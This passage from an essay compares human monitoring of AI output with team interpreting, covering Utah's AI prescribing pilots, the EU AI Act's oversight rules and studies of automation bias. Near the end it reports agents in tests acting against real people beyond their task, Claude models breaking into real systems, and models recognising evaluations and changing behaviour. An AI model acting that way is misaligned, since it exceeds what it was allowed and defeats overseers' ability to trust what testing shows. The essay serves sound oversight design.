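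Checking 100 patients isn't enough to establish that serious errors are rare. If doctors find none in the first 100, the true rate could still be as high as 3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). If they find none in 600, the limit falls to 0.5%. Both limits hold only if the doctors notice every serious error. If they noticed only 60%, the limits would be 5% and 0.8%.

Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. Automation bias could have raised that figure if the clinicians saw the recommendation before making up their own minds. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, is also one of the physicians overseeing the pilot, so the company is partly checking itself. Fadul told KSL that Nolla had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). Utah receives monthly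 reports, and its *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm.

Doctronic's renewal service is going through similar stages. Doctors were to review its output in real time for the first 250 patients and after the fact for the next 1,000, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the service. The state refused, saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, according to Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

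That answered the concern about the first stage but not the later ones. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that such designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous". The state's requirements for moving to the next stage matter most. After about three months, Doctronic was still in the first stage. Its doctors and software had disagreed in some cases, and the company rated the risk in those cases as minor to moderate at most, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Rating disagreements by risk is more informative than counting them, because a 96% agreement rate doesn't show whether the other 4% would have injured somebody.

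### Prompting, correcting or stopping

Prompts help interpreters considerably, and an AI agent can ask for one. Anthropic reports that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. These requests save the user from watching for every difficulty, but they work only when the system has some indication that it might be wrong, so a speech recogniser that transcribes "fourteen" as "forty" with high confidence won't ask about it.

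Correction suits captions because the monitor can change the text. It is less useful once an agent has sent a message or deleted a file, so the monitor needs to be able to stop such actions before they happen. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people in ways that went beyond their task. The institute paused its riskiest tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming them, including real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. The limits make the monitor's job easier because nobody has to stop an agent from reaching an outside system that it can't access.

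Stopping an AI system can also do harm. When a court interpreter asks for a pause, the witness waits, but if someone switches off bad captions, a deaf reader has no text to follow. An agent stopped halfway through reorganising a database may leave it in a worse state than if it had finished. The designer of a stop button therefore has to decide what happens after someone presses it, such as a switch to a human interpreter or a return to the last saved version.

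### Authority to intervene

Unlike booth partners, the Tokyo monitors had the authority to correct errors themselves. The European Union's AI Act gives the people who oversee high-risk AI systems similar authority. Under Article 14, the provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. In proportion to the circumstances, those people must be able to:

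- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it;
- stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

Another article of the Act requires the organisation using the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Captain Kraft probably would not have met this requirement, because he had studied only elementary Japanese for a year when he ruled on Japanese translations.

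These duties do not yet apply. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in certain sensitive areas, including biometric identification and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most live captioning and machine interpreting will probably fall outside the high-risk category anyway.

Article 14 leaves much of the design open. It sets no minimum for how many errors the monitor should catch or how long the output should be delayed. Skitka's second experiment gives reason to doubt that awareness of automation bias helps much, since training didn't help people notice what the machine had missed.

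People with the power to intervene may use it too much. The Tokyo monitors reworded a lot of good Japanese. An organisation that lets monitors edit output should therefore have someone review a sample of the edits, including those that changed correct output.

### Length of shift

Interpreters seem to be poor judges of their own fatigue, and people who monitor AI output may be too, so a fixed limit on shift length makes sense for both. Nobody has established what that limit should be for people monitoring AI.

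In a factory-style inspection task lasting about 90 minutes, people caught fewer defects when they believed a robot was sharing the work. Linda Onnasch, one of the researchers, expects a larger drop in longer, routine shifts with little feedback, according to Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*

Changing monitors frequently also has a drawback. A booth partner follows the debate before taking over, but a monitor who joins partway through an agent's four-hour task doesn't know what it has tried or what the last monitor allowed. If each new monitor watches for five minutes before a half-hour turn, the organisation pays for about a sixth more monitoring time. This overlap is probably worthwhile when the task has a lot of history, and unnecessary for captions of unrelated news items.

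It would be better to measure whether each monitor is still catching errors. Airports do this by occasionally showing baggage screeners a fake image of a weapon. A caption service could plant a wrong number in the text on the monitor's screen, as long as there was enough delay to remove it before it reached readers. Planting errors would also make them more frequent, which should make them easier to notice.

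### One monitor or two

Two people should catch more errors than one, unless each relies on the other. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) tested this in two experiments. Participants did several tasks at once, including cross-checking an automated system. Some checked it alone, and others shared the job with a partner. Of those who shared it, one group expected feedback only on the team's performance, while the other expected individual feedback as well.

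People who shared the job and expected only team feedback made fewer checks and found fewer of the system's failures than people working alone. The two partners together did no better than one person. Psychologists call this drop in effort social loafing, and it is one way responsibility becomes diffused. When people expected individual feedback, they checked about as carefully as those working alone, and adding a second person helped.

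Two people who each catch 60% of errors, and whose misses are unrelated, catch 84% between them. If sharing the job lowers each person's rate to 37%, together they catch only about 60% (1 − 0.63 × 0.63), the same as one person working alone.

People may also loaf when the partner is a robot. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek et al., 2023), 42 people looked for defects in images of circuit boards. Half worked alone. The other half believed they were working with a robot that had already inspected the boards, and they could see which defects it had marked. Late in the task, the robot missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of them, and people working with the robot found 3.3.

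The two groups spent about the same time on the boards and examined about as much of each image. The people with the robot were apparently looking without paying full attention, which a manager could not have detected from a log of their activity. An approval record showing that a person opened every file may also fail to reveal inattention. Cymek and her colleagues point out that the effect could be larger in an ordinary workplace, because the participants knew that researchers were watching.

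Similarly, in Skitka's second experiment, two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow the aid's wrong advice and to miss events it failed to announce.

Article 14 nevertheless requires two people to check the output in one use of AI, identifying someone remotely from their face or another physical trait. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum when they consider it disproportionate, though a false match in those fields could do some of the worst damage.

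"Separately" is the most useful word in the rule, because it should keep the second person from copying the first. Each may still be tempted to rely on the other's check, since both know there will be one. The Act also requires the system to log who verified the results. An organisation could use these logs to give each person feedback, which is what made the second monitor worthwhile in Cymek's experiments.

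Both people may still make the same mistake. A face recognition system proposes the person in its database who looks most similar, so a false match will often be a lookalike. If each checker wrongly confirmed 10% of false matches independently, both would confirm only 1%, but their errors are not independent when they are comparing the same two similar faces.

Another option, drawn from team interpreting, is to give the two people different jobs. One could check names and numbers against a written document while the other listened for meaning. Each would then know that nobody else was covering their part. This arrangement hasn't been tested against giving both people the same job, and it would leave only one person looking for each error.

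### Where in a chain to check

A captioning service that translates one English transcript into many languages is structured like a relay with one pivot, so one English-speaking editor can correct the transcript for everybody.

However, speech recognition may cause few of the errors. In Ioannidis's Greek translations, it clearly caused only two of the 28. If each recognition error caused one error in every language, an English editor could prevent at most two errors per language, while a bilingual monitor checking the Greek could in principle fix all 28. If there is money for only one salary, the Greek monitor would therefore prevent more errors when there are fewer than 14 languages. With 20 languages, the English editor would be the better choice, preventing up to 40 errors in total, but the Greek translation would still contain at least 26.

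People who supervise agents have to choose when to check. Checking a plan early can prevent much wasted work, but it can't catch later mistakes, and the plan may change. Checking just before an irreversible action covers everything up to that point, as long as the person can see the original request and the evidence. A person who sees only the last agent's summary may miss earlier errors, as an interpreter may when working from a colleague's interpretation instead of the original speech. Liu's agents did better when each could read the full record instead of the previous agent's note, and a human checker would probably benefit too if somebody marked the parts worth reading.

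### Where the comparison with interpreters fails

A human interpreter can't get far ahead of the speaker, so a partner can always keep up. AI systems can produce far more than anyone could read. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how, after Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents. A first scan selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. At one minute per transcript, reading the 9.2 million would take one person about 77 years of full-time work, and reading all 481 million would take about 4,000 years.

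With that much material, people can check only what another process selects for them. An earlier, smaller search missed one of the four incidents because it did not include the relevant transcripts. The reviewer in the second scan was also a Claude model checking the work of other Claude models, so it may share some of their blind spots. Interpreting booths have no such arrangement; the nearest equivalent would be a partner who heard only the sentences that a colleague of the interpreter had picked out.

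A machine's errors can also be as fluent as its correct sentences, so booth partners' skill at knowing when to listen harder may be of little use for monitoring a machine. The monitor has to check easy passages as carefully as difficult ones, or rely on software to mark the doubtful ones.

The third difference is that an AI system may behave differently when a situation looks like a test. Interpreters presumably take more care when an examiner is listening, but they have a real audience either way. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening,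 some faster than the institute had expected.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. In Anthropic's audits, tools that examine the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that this figure does not show how much the behaviour changed or whether it got better or worse.

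Even so, it weakens the case for relaxing oversight based on an early trial. Utah's plan assumes that a system that does well while doctors approve every prescription will keep doing well when they review only a weekly sample. That is reasonable for software that picks an acne cream from a fixed list. For a general-purpose agent, good behaviour under close review is weaker evidence of how it will behave later, so the people in charge would need to keep checking random samples of its ordinary work for as long as they use it.
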